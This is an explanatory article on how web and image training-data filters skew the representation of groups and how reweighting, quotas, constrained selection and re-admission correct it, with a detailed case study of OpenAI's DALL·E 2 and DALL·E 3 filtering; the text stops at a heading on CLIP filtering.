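# Correcting the skew that filters introduce into training data: quotas, reweighting, constrained selection and re-admission

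## How a filter skews training data, and four ways to correct it

Developers train large language models and image generators on very large collections of text and pictures, mostly copied from the public web. Many of these collections draw on Common Crawl, an archive that held around 250 billion web pages in late 2023 and grew by three to five billion a month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). A lot of that material is useless for training (error messages, menus, boilerplate), so developers filter it. A *filter* is a rule or classifier that decides whether each item enters the training set. The *pool* is the data before filtering, and the *survivors* are the items the filter keeps.

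Text filters mostly take one of three forms. A blocklist drops every document that contains a listed word. Developers filtered C4, an English web corpus, this way with a public list of obscene terms. Heuristic rules use measures that a program can compute quickly, such as the number of words, the number of repeated lines or the ratio of symbols to words. A quality classifier scores each document by comparing it with a reference set that its developers consider good, such as Wikipedia or books, and they keep the documents that score above a cut-off. Many pipelines also run a language identifier, which estimates how likely a page is to be in English (or another wanted language) and drops the page if that likelihood is too low.

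Few of these filters contain a line about women, Nigerians or speakers of a dialect. They can still remove such groups unevenly. A *group*, or stratum, is any part of the data that a correction treats separately: a dialect, a language, a topic, a class of images, a demographic group. Its *retention rate* is the share of its items in the pool that the filter keeps. Write $s_g$ for group $g$'s share of the pool, $r_g$ for its retention rate, and $r$ for the retention rate of the pool as a whole. Its share among the survivors is then

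$$s'_g = s_g \cdot \frac{r_g}{r}$$

and shares hold steady only if every group has the same retention rate. A gap opens as soon as the rule measures some feature, length for instance, that runs differently in one group's documents. OpenAI ran into this with pictures, when its filters for sexual and violent images shifted the balance between women and men in the data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator.

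*Filter-induced skew* is the change in composition between the original pool and the data that passes the filter. It includes changes within groups as well as changes in their shares. For example, a group can keep its share of the data even if the filter removes its informal writing and keeps its press releases.

### Ten filters on ten million websites

Skew in web text is hard to measure because pages seldom carry a label for who wrote them. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) labelled websites using the "about me" and "about us" pages on which site owners describe themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites with such a page from 24 snapshots of Common Crawl, dating from 2020 to 2023. They extracted a topic (one of 50 clusters) from each self-description, along with whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation, the occupations people claimed, and where possible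 a country. They used the self-descriptions only for labelling, and ran ten filters on one other page chosen at random from each site.

The ten filters were four quality classifiers with different reference sets, a score from a small language model trained on Wikipedia, DeepMind's heuristic rules for its Gopher model, and four language identifiers.

The Gopher rules removed 47% of the pages in the cluster "fashion, women" and 19% of those in "law, legal". The fashion cluster is named after its most common words, so "women" describes what the sites are about, not the sex of whoever runs them. Of the fashion pages, a third fell outside the length limits of 50 to 100,000 words (compared with 13% of legal pages), a quarter broke a rule against repetition (compared with 9%), and a fifth contained fewer than two of eight common English words such as "the" and "of" (compared with 5%). When the researchers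 read a sample of pages from heavily filtered clusters, they found lists of product names and specifications from sites that probably relied on photographs.

Some of that loss is intended, since a list of product codes contains little prose to learn from. But the loss also varies by occupation. The same rules removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers' sites and 38% from illustrators' sites, compared with 16% from counsellors' sites.

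The most striking regional gap came from CLD2, a language identifier, which removed pages from sites associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. The cut-off in that test removed only about 5% of all pages, so the regional mix of the remaining pages changed much less than the ratio might suggest. Topic explains part of the gap, because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a cluster about industrial equipment that most filters score low. But with topic and page length held constant, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent under all four language identifiers. Lucy and colleagues point to two causes: the identifiers mislabel English text that is full of foreign names, and many pages really do mix languages or print a translation beside the English.

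For the quality classifiers, the choice of reference set mattered most. One learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and keeping only its top-scoring tenth of pages raised news sites from 1.4% of the data to 4.5%. Nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals'. Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse, because individuals have no editors. They also found that a country's scores did not track its gross domestic product.

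The study has limits that matter for any correction built on it. Every page had already passed a mild English test, so the sample excluded the pages that a language filter is most likely to remove. The team ran each filter alone, although real pipelines combine them, and chose illustrative cut-offs for the scored filters. It left out race and gender, which few people state on such pages, and did not train language models on the filtered pages to measure the effect of the gaps. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) have since audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which screen a finished model's output, on web sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. Mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans were flagged significantly more often than others. The audit tested sentences about these groups, which their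 members did not necessarily write.

### What a quality score rewards

If a classifier's score measured how useful a document is for training, one could at least argue that an uneven outcome reflected uneven documents. A study that first appeared in October 2025 makes that harder to maintain. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained classifiers in the standard way, to tell a small reference set from a large web corpus, and examined what rose to the top. For an ideal classifier the score of a document $x$ is

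$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{pool}}(x)}$$

which rises with the ratio of the two probabilities. Any trait that is common in the reference set and rare in the pool therefore lifts the score, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

Length turned out to be such a trait. With OpenOrca as the reference set (about three million step-by-step answers produced with GPT models, on average shorter than web pages), the classifier gave shorter texts higher scores. Filtering OpenOrca by length did not remove the bias. It disappeared only when the researchers also picked web examples to match the shorter lengths. A classifier that used KnowledgePile as its reference set had no such bias, so the bias comes from a particular pairing of reference set and pool. Nait Saada and colleagues did not study groups of writers, but their result suggests that the OpenOrca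 classifier could favor a community that writes short posts, while Gopher's minimum length puts the same posts at a disadvantage.

The classifiers are still useful. Models of 350 million parameters did better on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, when they trained on the classifier's selection, and with most reference sets the results improved as the selection got stricter. But the selected data did not come to resemble the reference set, since models trained under strict selection often got worse at predicting the reference texts. In one test the researchers used a classifier to build a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy, and a model trained on data from a second round of filtering, with that set as the reference, reached 53.8%. The researchers think the method works more by discarding documents typical of the noisy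 web than by finding good ones.

Letting rejected documents back in risks losing a real gain, but the score is weak evidence that any particular document deserved rejection. The score is also distinct from *data quality*, which means how well a model trained on a fixed amount of the data does on stated benchmarks. Even data quality depends on the choice of benchmarks. Nait Saada and colleagues found no reference set that did best on all of theirs, and a benchmark that contains none of a dialect cannot measure what a model gains from reading it.

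### One pool, four corrections

Suppose a pool contains 100,000 documents, 80,000 from group A and 20,000 from group B. A filter keeps 40,000 from A and 4,000 from B. The retention rates are 50% and 20%, so B's share falls from 20% of the pool to 9.1% of the kept documents. A developer who wants to correct this has to choose a *target distribution*, the mix of groups to aim for. For now, the target is the pool's original mix of 80% A and 20% B.

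**Weighting.** The developer can leave the survivors as they are and make some of them count for more. During training a model adjusts itself to lower its loss, a number for how badly it predicts each document. An *importance weight* is a factor on that loss:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(x)}$$

With one weight for each group, B gets 0.20 / 0.0909 = 2.2 and A gets 0.80 / 0.909 = 0.88. Only the ratio of the weights affects the mix, so A can stay at 1 and B can be weighted by 2.5. B's 4,000 documents then count as 10,000 beside A's 40,000, or 20% of the total. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) justify this weighting in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* on the grounds that the weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss under the target distribution.

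The estimate does get noisier, because a few documents now carry more of the total. *Effective sample size* expresses this as the number of equally weighted items that would give the same statistical precision. The usual formula, which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) credits to Kish in 1965, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

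Here the formula gives 50,000² / (40,000 × 1² + 4,000 × 2.5²) = 2.5 billion / 65,000, or about 38,500 out of 44,000, a reduction of about one-eighth. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for survey weights, states that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the quantity being estimated. Filter corrections break this assumption whenever the model's loss differs between A and B, so the figure is a rough guide.

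Reweighting also adds no variety, because even at a weight of 2.5 the model still sees only 4,000 distinct documents from B. If the developer implements the weight by repeating documents, the model may also memorise them more, since Albalak and colleagues report that memorisation increases with how often a text recurs in the data.

A **quota** reserves a fixed number or share of the selected data for a group. If the total stays at 44,000 and 20% is reserved for B, the selection contains 8,800 documents from B and 35,200 from A, which is 44% of each group's documents in the pool. If the filter produces scores and the developer takes the best-scoring documents from each group, the quota is equivalent to a *per-group threshold*, a separate cut-off for each group, set so that 44% of each passes. B's cut-off falls and A's rises. About 4,800 documents from B that had failed replace the same number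 from A that had passed.

Whether that lowers data quality depends on whether A and B documents with equal scores are equally useful. If they are, the swap replaces better documents with worse ones. If the filter gives B documents lower scores because of something like length, the swap may not lower quality. Finding out which is true takes a training run, because the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

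A blocklist doesn't score documents, so a developer can't use it to rank the ones it rejects. A developer who fills the quota only with documents that passed the filter has just 4,000 from B and must cut A to 16,000. This restores B's 20% share but discards more than half of the documents that passed.

**Constrained selection.** The developer uses an optimiser to find the subset of a given size with the highest total score (or the best value on some richer measure, such as topic coverage), subject to a minimum size for each group. If B must make up at least 15% of 44,000 documents, but the best subset without that condition has only 4,000 from B, the optimiser adds B documents only until it reaches the minimum, giving 6,600 from B and 37,400 from A. If B already made up 18%, the condition would change nothing, whereas a fixed quota prevents a group from exceeding its number as well as from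 falling below it.

**Re-admission.** The developer can return rejected items to the training set, unchanged or rewritten. Putting back 6,000 of the 16,000 rejected B documents gives B 10,000 of the 50,000 documents, again 20%. A loses no documents and the training set grows, but it now includes 6,000 documents that the filter was meant to keep out.

| | From A | From B | B's share | Rejected documents let in |
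|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 40,000 | 4,000 | 9.1% | 0 |
| Weight of 2.5 on B | 40,000 | 4,000 | 20% (weighted) | 0 |
| Quota of 20% | 35,200 | 8,800 | 20% | 4,800 |
| At least 15% from B | 37,400 | 6,600 | 15% | 2,600 |
| Re-admission | 40,000 | 10,000 | 20% | 6,000 |

Weighting, a quota and re-admission can each bring B's share back to 20% without restoring B's original mix of documents. Suppose half of B's 20,000 documents are formal and half informal, and the 4,000 that survive the filter are all formal. Weighting leaves B entirely formal. A quota filled by score may do no better, because the next 4,800 documents could all come from the 6,000 formal ones that were rejected. Re-admitting 6,000 of the rejected documents at random would bring back about 3,750 informal ones, making B about 37.5% informal, compared with 50% in the original pool.

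### When nothing survives

Push the example further and let the filter keep no B documents at all. The denominator of B's importance weight is now zero, so the weight is undefined. It is no use to pick a very large number instead, because there is no document to attach it to. The general argument takes one line. The expected weighted loss over the filtered data is

$$\sum_{x:\,p_{\text{filtered}}(x)>0} p_{\text{filtered}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(x)}\,\ell(x) \;=\; \sum_{x:\,p_{\text{filtered}}(x)>0} p_{\text{target}}(x)\,\ell(x)$$

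where $\ell(x)$ is the loss on document $x$. The sum on the right equals the loss under the target only if it leaves nothing out, that is, if every kind of document with a positive probability under the target also has one in the filtered data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) puts the consequence bluntly: without this condition, importance weighting is "inapplicable without modification".

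The modification adds data from elsewhere. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) split the target into the part the training data cover and the part they miss. They weight the training data for the covered part and use a separate sample from the target for the missing part. For a filtered corpus, that means going back to the pool, or outside it, for the documents the filter removed. The condition also applies within a group. In the example of formal and informal writing, no weight on the 4,000 formal documents can replace the informal half.

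Reweighting also works poorly when only a few documents from a group survive the filter. If 40 documents from B survive, each needs a weight of 250 to bring B to 20%, and the effective sample size of the whole set of 40,040 drops to about 980. *Mandoline* (2021) describes the same effect when a classifier estimates the weights and only a handful of source examples resemble the target. Adding some randomness to the filter avoids this problem. Albalak and colleagues note that the builders of GPT-3 let in some low-scoring web pages by chance because they worried that their reference set did not contain every sort of good document.

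### Which mix to aim at

The example treated the pool's 20% as the share to restore, but a developer could defend other targets. Formal definitions leave the choice open. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) defines a representative dataset as one whose group shares are close to a target vector, which someone has to choose. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), summarising earlier work by Rolf and colleagues, likewise separates a group's prevalence in the population from its allocation in the training data, which the practitioner sets.

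Anyone can measure the pool's mix, and matching it undoes only the skew the filter introduced. But the pool's mix depends on who publishes on the web and whom the crawler reached, and there is no particular reason to treat it as fair. Using population shares instead requires choosing a population, and B's share can differ among a country's residents, a language's speakers and the model's users. For a system whose use is known, such as a search engine, *GIO* (2023), a paper on selecting training data, recommends matching a representative sample of real queries, and warns that any bias or gap in the target set passes into the selected data.

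Equal shares depend entirely on how the groups are drawn, so they are less neutral than they sound. If the groups are languages A and B, each gets half the data. If B is counted as two dialects, each of the three groups gets a third, so B's speakers together get two-thirds.

Some targets deliberately give a marginalised group more than its population share. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), which deals with the people in generated output rather than training data, sets such targets by multiplying each group's population share by its own factor, then rescaling the results to add up to one. It argues that "increase minority visibility" is not yet a target, because a target must specify which groups benefit, by what rule and how much, who gives up share, and what the adjustment is meant to remedy. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), on generated images, also tests a compromise that mixes estimated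 real-world shares with equal ones.

In the example, a developer who weights the 44,000 survivors to reach a target gives up quite different amounts depending on the target. The 30% population share is invented for illustration.

| Target | B's share | Weight on B relative to A | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter's output, left alone | 9.1% | 1 | 44,000 |
| The pool | 20% | 2.5 | 38,500 |
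| A population that is 30% B | 30% | 4.3 | 28,800 |
| Halfway from the pool to equal shares | 35% | 5.4 | 24,300 |
| That population, with a factor of 2 for B | 46% | 8.6 | 16,500 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 10 | 14,500 |

The table shows the trade-offs between these options, but it isn't enough to rank them, because the groups don't share the gains and losses equally. Choosing a row means judging how much precision on the whole dataset, most of which comes from A, to give up for a larger share of B. The top row belongs in the comparison too, because a developer who applies no correction trains on data that is 9.1% B, a share that nobody chose and few would defend.

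A developer can choose the mix by results rather than by demographic shares. One common measure is *worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst (worst-class accuracy, when the groups are classes of images). The developer looks for the allocation that raises this figure. That allocation may match neither the pool nor any population, since some groups need more examples than others to reach the same accuracy. Choosing this measure is still a judgment about whose errors count, because the mix that is best for the worst-off group often doesn't give the best average accuracy. The measure also leaves out any group that nobody thought to label.

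## DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3: reweighting, then looser filters

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, which generates pictures from written prompts, on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. In a 2022 post on the steps it took before training, OpenAI described how it filtered those images, how the filters changed the balance between women and men, and how it used importance weights to restore that balance without labelling anyone's gender. For DALL·E 3, a year later, it changed the filters themselves.

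### A filter tuned to miss little

OpenAI built classifiers to keep graphic violence and sexual content out of the training data. For each category, it wrote a definition and collected a few hundred positive and negative examples. It then looked for harder cases in two ways. To reduce false alarms, people labelled images that the current classifier had flagged, using a cut-off loose enough that most were harmless. To find what the classifier was missing, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different splits of the labelled data, noted which violating images they tended to pass, and had people label other images that looked similar.

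For the final run, OpenAI chose a cut-off that would catch nearly all the bad images even if it also caught many good ones. It reasoned that a developer can always teach a model something new with more data, but making a model forget is much harder. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI said most of those images did not violate its content policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings. One copy was trained on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended, but its output also changed for prompts that had nothing to do with sex or violence. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model tended to produce more images of men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only images of men.

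The filters took only images as input, but each image had a caption, so OpenAI estimated the skew by comparing how often a handful of keywords appeared in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%.

Together, those figures mean that the ratio of "woman" to "man" in the captions fell by about 8.5% (0.86 / 0.94 = 0.915). That shift is too small to explain the result for chief executives. Suppose 75% of the unfiltered model's chief executives were men. An 8.5% fall in the ratio of women to men would have raised that to about 77%. To reach 95%, the filter would have had to remove about 85% of the pictures of female chief executives and 6% of the male ones, which is hard to believe of ordinary business portraits. Perhaps the model amplified the shift, or perhaps OpenAI looked at only a few samples. We can't tell, because OpenAI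 published no count for this prompt.

### Two possible causes

OpenAI offered two hypotheses for why the filters removed more images of women. First, even if women and men appear equally often on the web, images of women may be sexualised more often, so even an accurate filter would remove more of them. Second, OpenAI may have introduced bias through the way it built the classifiers or defined the categories, despite its efforts to prevent this.

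Outside evidence supports the second. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three widely used classifiers that flag images as "not safe for work". They flagged harmless images of women more often than harmless images of men, even when the women were doing everyday things. OpenAI built its own classifiers, so the audit shows only that the problem is common in tools of this kind.

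The two hypotheses call for different remedies. If the removed images were sexual, the developer can't put them back without defeating the purpose of the filter, and reweighting the remaining images is a sensible second best. If they were false positives, a better classifier or a looser cut-off would recover them at little risk. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images were harmless, which suggests that there were many to recover, but it did not report how many of those showed women.

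### Weights from a deliberately weak classifier

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI used weights to correct the skew from filtering. Its example was a dataset of half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining images are cats. Giving every dog image a weight of 2 restores the balance.

That works when someone has already decided to count cats and dogs. OpenAI wanted a method that would find the affected categories by itself, and used one similar to an approach published by Choi and colleagues in 2019. The steps were:

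1. Draw equal numbers of images from the pool and from the survivors.
2. Train a classifier to estimate which of the two sets an image came from.
3. Run the classifier on every surviving image and convert its estimate into a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

4. Multiply the training loss on each image by its weight.

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The unfiltered set is the whole pool, including the images the filter kept, so the classifier compares how common a kind of image is in each set rather than sorting kept images from removed ones.

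The weight has a simple meaning. With $r$ again the retention rate of the whole pool, let $s(x)$ be the share of images like $x$ that the filter keeps (not a quality score, as it was earlier). The formula for a group's share among the survivors then carries over to single images:

$$p_{\text{filtered}}(x) = p_{\text{pool}}(x)\cdot\frac{s(x)}{r}$$

Because the classifier trains on equal numbers from both sets, the ratio of its two estimates equals the ratio of these two probabilities, so

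$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(x)} = \frac{r}{s(x)}$$

In the cat and dog example, $r$ is 0.375. Dogs get a weight of 0.375 / 0.25 = 1.5 and cats get 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. The ratio between them is 2, as before. With OpenAI's retention rate of about 95%, a weight of 4 means the filter kept about 24% of images of that kind.

A classifier that is too accurate removes the correction. If it learns the filter's exact rule, which either keeps or removes any given image, then every surviving image has $s(x) = 1$, because an identical image would also survive. Every survivor therefore gets the same weight, $r$, which leaves the mix of images unchanged.

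A classifier that can't tell any images apart fails too. It estimates $s(x) = r$ for everything, and every weight is 1. The method needs something between the two. Take an invented pool with 100,000 pictures of women and 100,000 of men, and let the filter remove 14% and 6% of them, so that $r$ is 0.90:

| What the classifier can tell apart | Weight on surviving women | Weight on surviving men | Women's share of the weighted data |
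|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 47.8% |
| Women from men | 1.05 | 0.96 | 50% |
| Exactly what the filter keeps and removes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 47.8% |

The middle row works for any set of categories. If the pool holds $N$ images in a category and the filter keeps a fraction $s$ of them, the remaining $sN$ images each get a weight of $r/s$, for a total weight of $rN$. Every category is therefore scaled by the same factor $r$, so the categories keep the proportions they had in the pool.

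OpenAI kept its classifier small by using a linear probe on a small version of CLIP. CLIP is an OpenAI model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers, so that an image and the caption that describes it get similar lists. A linear probe turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability. OpenAI wanted the classifier to be smoother than the filters, so that it would detect the broad categories they had affected without predicting confidently whether any particular image would pass.

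The blur also avoids zero denominators, because a broad category such as "pictures of women outdoors" still has images that can stand in for the removed ones. These may be quite different from the originals, since the weighted data match the pool only in the features that the probe picks up.

Reweighting gives the largest weights to the surviving images that most resemble the removed ones. For women, that could mean swimwear more than office portraits, so the method may restore women's representation partly by increasing the weight on the kind of picture the filter was more likely to remove. An explicit image that slipped through would get one of the highest weights. OpenAI had tuned its filters to let very few of those through, which limits the damage, but it did not report whether the reweighted model produced more explicit images than the model trained on filtered data without reweighting.

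Weights can also encourage memorisation, as repeated documents do. In the same post, OpenAI reported that its earlier models sometimes reproduced training images, and traced this to images with many near-duplicates in the data. It removed the near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, and then found no copied images in a search with 50,000 prompts. OpenAI did not say whether the model it tested was trained with the weights. It also published no keyword counts for the duplicates, though deduplication removed about five times as many images as the safety filters did and could have introduced its own skew.

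### What the weights restored

OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model using the new image weights instead of training a new one. The model then behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had already found. OpenAI also repeated the keyword count, multiplying each caption by the weight of its image. The reductions of 14% and 6% became 1% and −1%.

The post lists "man" and "woman" in the opposite order from those figures, but presumably "woman" ended up 1% less frequent than in the pool and "man" 1% more frequent. Either way, the correction brought the ratio between the two words to within about 2% of its original value, from 8.5% below it.

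Reweighting seems to reduce precision only slightly. If the two words were equally common in the pool, weights that cancelled losses of 14% and 6% would reduce the effective sample size of those captions by only about 0.2%. The true reduction is larger because weights also vary among pictures of women and among pictures of men, but OpenAI did not publish how much they vary. Even so, this skew is much easier to correct than one in which a group has lost most of its items.

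The 1% figure describes the weighted training set, not the images a model generates, so it confirms only that the weights did roughly what OpenAI designed them to do. OpenAI found it reassuring that weights computed from images improved a measure based on text, though it acknowledged that the measure was only a proxy. The check is less independent than it appears, because CLIP learned its image features by matching images to captions. The reweighting reduced the shift for most, but not all, of the keywords OpenAI checked, and OpenAI gave figures for only two.

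A count of women and men in the outputs of all three models (unfiltered, filtered and reweighted) would have been better evidence, but OpenAI's post doesn't include one.

Reweighting aimed to match the unfiltered data, including its existing biases. OpenAI said explicitly that it wanted to keep the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one, and it treated bias in the original data as a separate, harder problem. Even if reweighting had fully worked for the prompt "a ceo", the model would still have produced more men than women, as the unfiltered model did.

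In another post about DALL·E 2, OpenAI announced a later correction with a different target, which was to reflect "the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI applied it to the system around the model, after training, and used it when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds when the technique was used. Counts of women in the released product's images from then on therefore reflect both corrections.

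### Captions, prompts and apparent amplification

How far a correction to the training data can go depends partly on whether the model exaggerates the data's imbalance or only repeats it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training data, LAION, was public at the time. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts (such as "A photo of the face of an engineer") and compared the results with training images whose captions named the same occupation. A classifier estimated whether each face was a woman's or a man's.

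Their measure of amplification is the increase in distance from an even split. If $T$ is the percentage of women in the training images and $G$ is the percentage in the generated ones,

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated ones, so $A$ is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which looks like strong amplification.

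But the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the captions did, more often for people whose gender was unusual in the job. Captions gave the gender for 68% of the images of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. An image captioned "female mechanic" raises the share of women in the training data, but it has little effect on what the model draws when the prompt is just "mechanic". Women made up 10% of the engineers in training images whose captions contained no gender words, the same share as in the generated images.

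Occupations could also mean different things. Captions containing "president" often referred to the president of a company or a club, while the model tended to draw the president of a country, often the United States. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that matched the prompts more closely:

| Comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average amplification, in percentage points |
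|---|---|
| Prompts against random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, for captions without gender words | 2.05 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when the captions match the prompts better, and most of the rest disappears when they are identical. But even with both restrictions, amplification remained statistically significant for two of the four prompts. The study also left out occupations where the imbalance changed direction between training and output, and it covered only English captions and two genders.

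This does not overturn OpenAI's comparison, which gave the same prompt to a filtered model and an unfiltered one. A mismatch between prompts and captions affected both models, so it can't by itself account for the difference between them. The mismatch does change how to read the keyword count, because pictures with "woman" in the caption are not a random sample of pictures of women. If many of them come from fashion and stock photography, the filter could easily remove 14% of them and a very different share of pictures captioned with a chief executive's name. The prompt "a ceo" depends mostly on the pictures captioned with names. A weight that brings "woman" back to within 1% of its old frequency may therefore undercorrect or overcorrect the results for that prompt.

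It also makes the jump to "almost only men" harder to attribute to the model. If image models mostly reproduce the gender balance of the training images that match the prompt, then either the filter removed an unusually large share of the pictures of women in business, or the result came from a small sample. One prompt is weak evidence either way, because the wording of a prompt can change the result a lot. With Stable Diffusion, "a portrait photo of an attorney" gave 9.4% women and "a photo of an attorney at work" gave 65.1%.

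### DALL·E 3: letting more images in

For its next image generator, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the categories it cared about most, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). OpenAI credits these changes with a larger training set and less bias against generating women, who had been overrepresented among the images that the sexual-content filter removed.

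This counts as re-admission, although OpenAI moved the filter's cut-off instead of selecting rejected images individually. Unlike reweighting, it adds pictures of women to the training data, and the borderline images that passed the old filter need no extra weight. It also suits the second hypothesis, because a lower false-positive rate restores the harmless images that the old filter wrongly removed. OpenAI did not say whether it also kept the weights.

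OpenAI gives no figure for the claim about women. It could have supported the claim by repeating the keyword count from 2022, which took only a few minutes on hundreds of millions of captions. A stronger test would train two models on the same pool, one with the old filters and one with the new, and compare their pictures for the same prompts. Comparing DALL·E 2 with DALL·E 3 doesn't isolate the effect of the filters, because DALL·E 3 was a different model with different data, drawn partly from licensed sources.

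Prompt rewriting makes the finished product even harder to interpret. When a ChatGPT user asked for a picture, the chatbot expanded the request into a more detailed prompt and passed it to DALL·E 3. During an early trial, OpenAI found that the people in the images tended to be white, young and female, and adjusted the rewriting to describe more varied people. Its evaluation of demographic bias then tested whether the rewriter added race and gender to the right prompts, and in what proportions. This test reveals very little about the training filters, since the rewriter may be the reason a portrait of a veterinarian shows a woman.

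The looser filters may also have led the model to produce more explicit material. Early versions of DALL·E 3 could still generate nudity and sexual content, and sometimes produced suggestive images for innocent prompts, such as a person having a picnic. This happened with both men and women but was most noticeable with women. OpenAI did not attribute the problem to the looser filters, and it had no version of DALL·E 3 with the old filters for comparison. It addressed the problem partly by controlling the model's output, using a classifier that checked finished images and a method that steered the model away from suggestive results. On a set of prompts designed to provoke such images, the rate fell to 0.7% in the launch version.

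Checking finished images instead of training data can still treat women and men unequally. On one of OpenAI's test sets, the best version of the output classifier flagged 10.4% of the harmless images, down from 22.3% for the first version. OpenAI did not report this rate separately for women and men. If the classifier wrongly flagged images of women more often, as the classifiers that Leu and colleagues tested did, the product would block harmless pictures of women more often even if the training data were perfectly balanced.

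### OpenAI's documents from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI did publish a count of DALL·E 3's outputs in the end, as a baseline for its successor. In March 2025 it replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with image generation built into GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contains results for prompts that left gender open, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person":

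| | Women, in pictures of individuals | Women, in pictures of groups | Prompts for individuals that gave more than one gender in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 14% | 35% | 35% |
| GPT-4o image generation | 21% | 44% | 46% |

In 2023 OpenAI described DALL·E 3's default output as disproportionately female, and in 2025 it found that the same product's images of individuals were 86% male. Both findings can be true, because the first came from a trial in which users wrote their own requests, the second used OpenAI's list of unspecific prompts, and OpenAI changed the prompt rewriting after the early trial. Neither finding can serve as a test of the looser filters, but the 2025 result does show that those filters and the rewriting together had not solved the problem for prompts like "a doctor". For 65% of the prompts for individuals, DALL·E 3 produced the same gender 20 times in a row.

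The addendum does not explain how OpenAI filtered the training images for the new generator, or whether it weighted them. For future improvements, OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples at a later stage of training. According to the main GPT-4o system card, OpenAI removes explicit content, such as graphic sexual material and child sexual abuse material, from its image-generation datasets, as it did for earlier systems.

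The documents from 2026 contain even less about group balance. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, covers how the company blocks forbidden prompts and images, and has no section on training data or demographic bias. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, has one paragraph on data. In it, OpenAI says it filters rigorously for quality and risk, and uses safety classifiers to prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content. The card gives no cut-offs, no share of images removed and no counts by group, and its tests measure how often unsafe pictures get through. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI still uses the weights from 2022, whether the looser filters of 2023 remain in place, or whether the current filters remove more women than men.

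## Balancing image and caption data for CLIP models

Filters for public collections of captioned images often remove most of the pool, far more than OpenAI's safety filters did. Many of these filters rely on CLIP, the model behind DALL·E 2's weights.

A CLIP model has two halves, one that turns images into lists of numbers and one that does the same for captions. Training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together and pushes the lists for mismatched pairs apart. OpenAI trained the first CLIP model on 400 million English image-caption pairs, and other groups have since trained their own. A trained model can sort pictures into categories it was not specifically trained to recognize, for example by checking whether a photograph's list is closer to the list for "cat" or "dog". This is called zero-shot classification, and it is usually tested on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs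 that mostly show things other than people. CLIP models can also do retrieval, which means searching a collection for the caption that matches a picture or the picture that matches a caption.

The captions come from alt text, the description that a web page supplies for people who can't see an image. It is often missing or useless. On the home pages of the million most popular websites, 22% of images have no alt text, and 11% of those that do have something like "blank", according to figures that Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) cite in *Who's in and who's out?*

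A CLIP filter compares the two lists for each pair and drops the pair if the lists' similarity is below a cut-off. LAION used cut-offs of 0.28 and 0.3. The standard version of DataComp, a benchmark for ways of selecting image data, keeps the best-scoring 30% of its pool. Developers chose these cut-offs because the resulting models did well on tests such as ImageNet.

### Which pairs pass the filter

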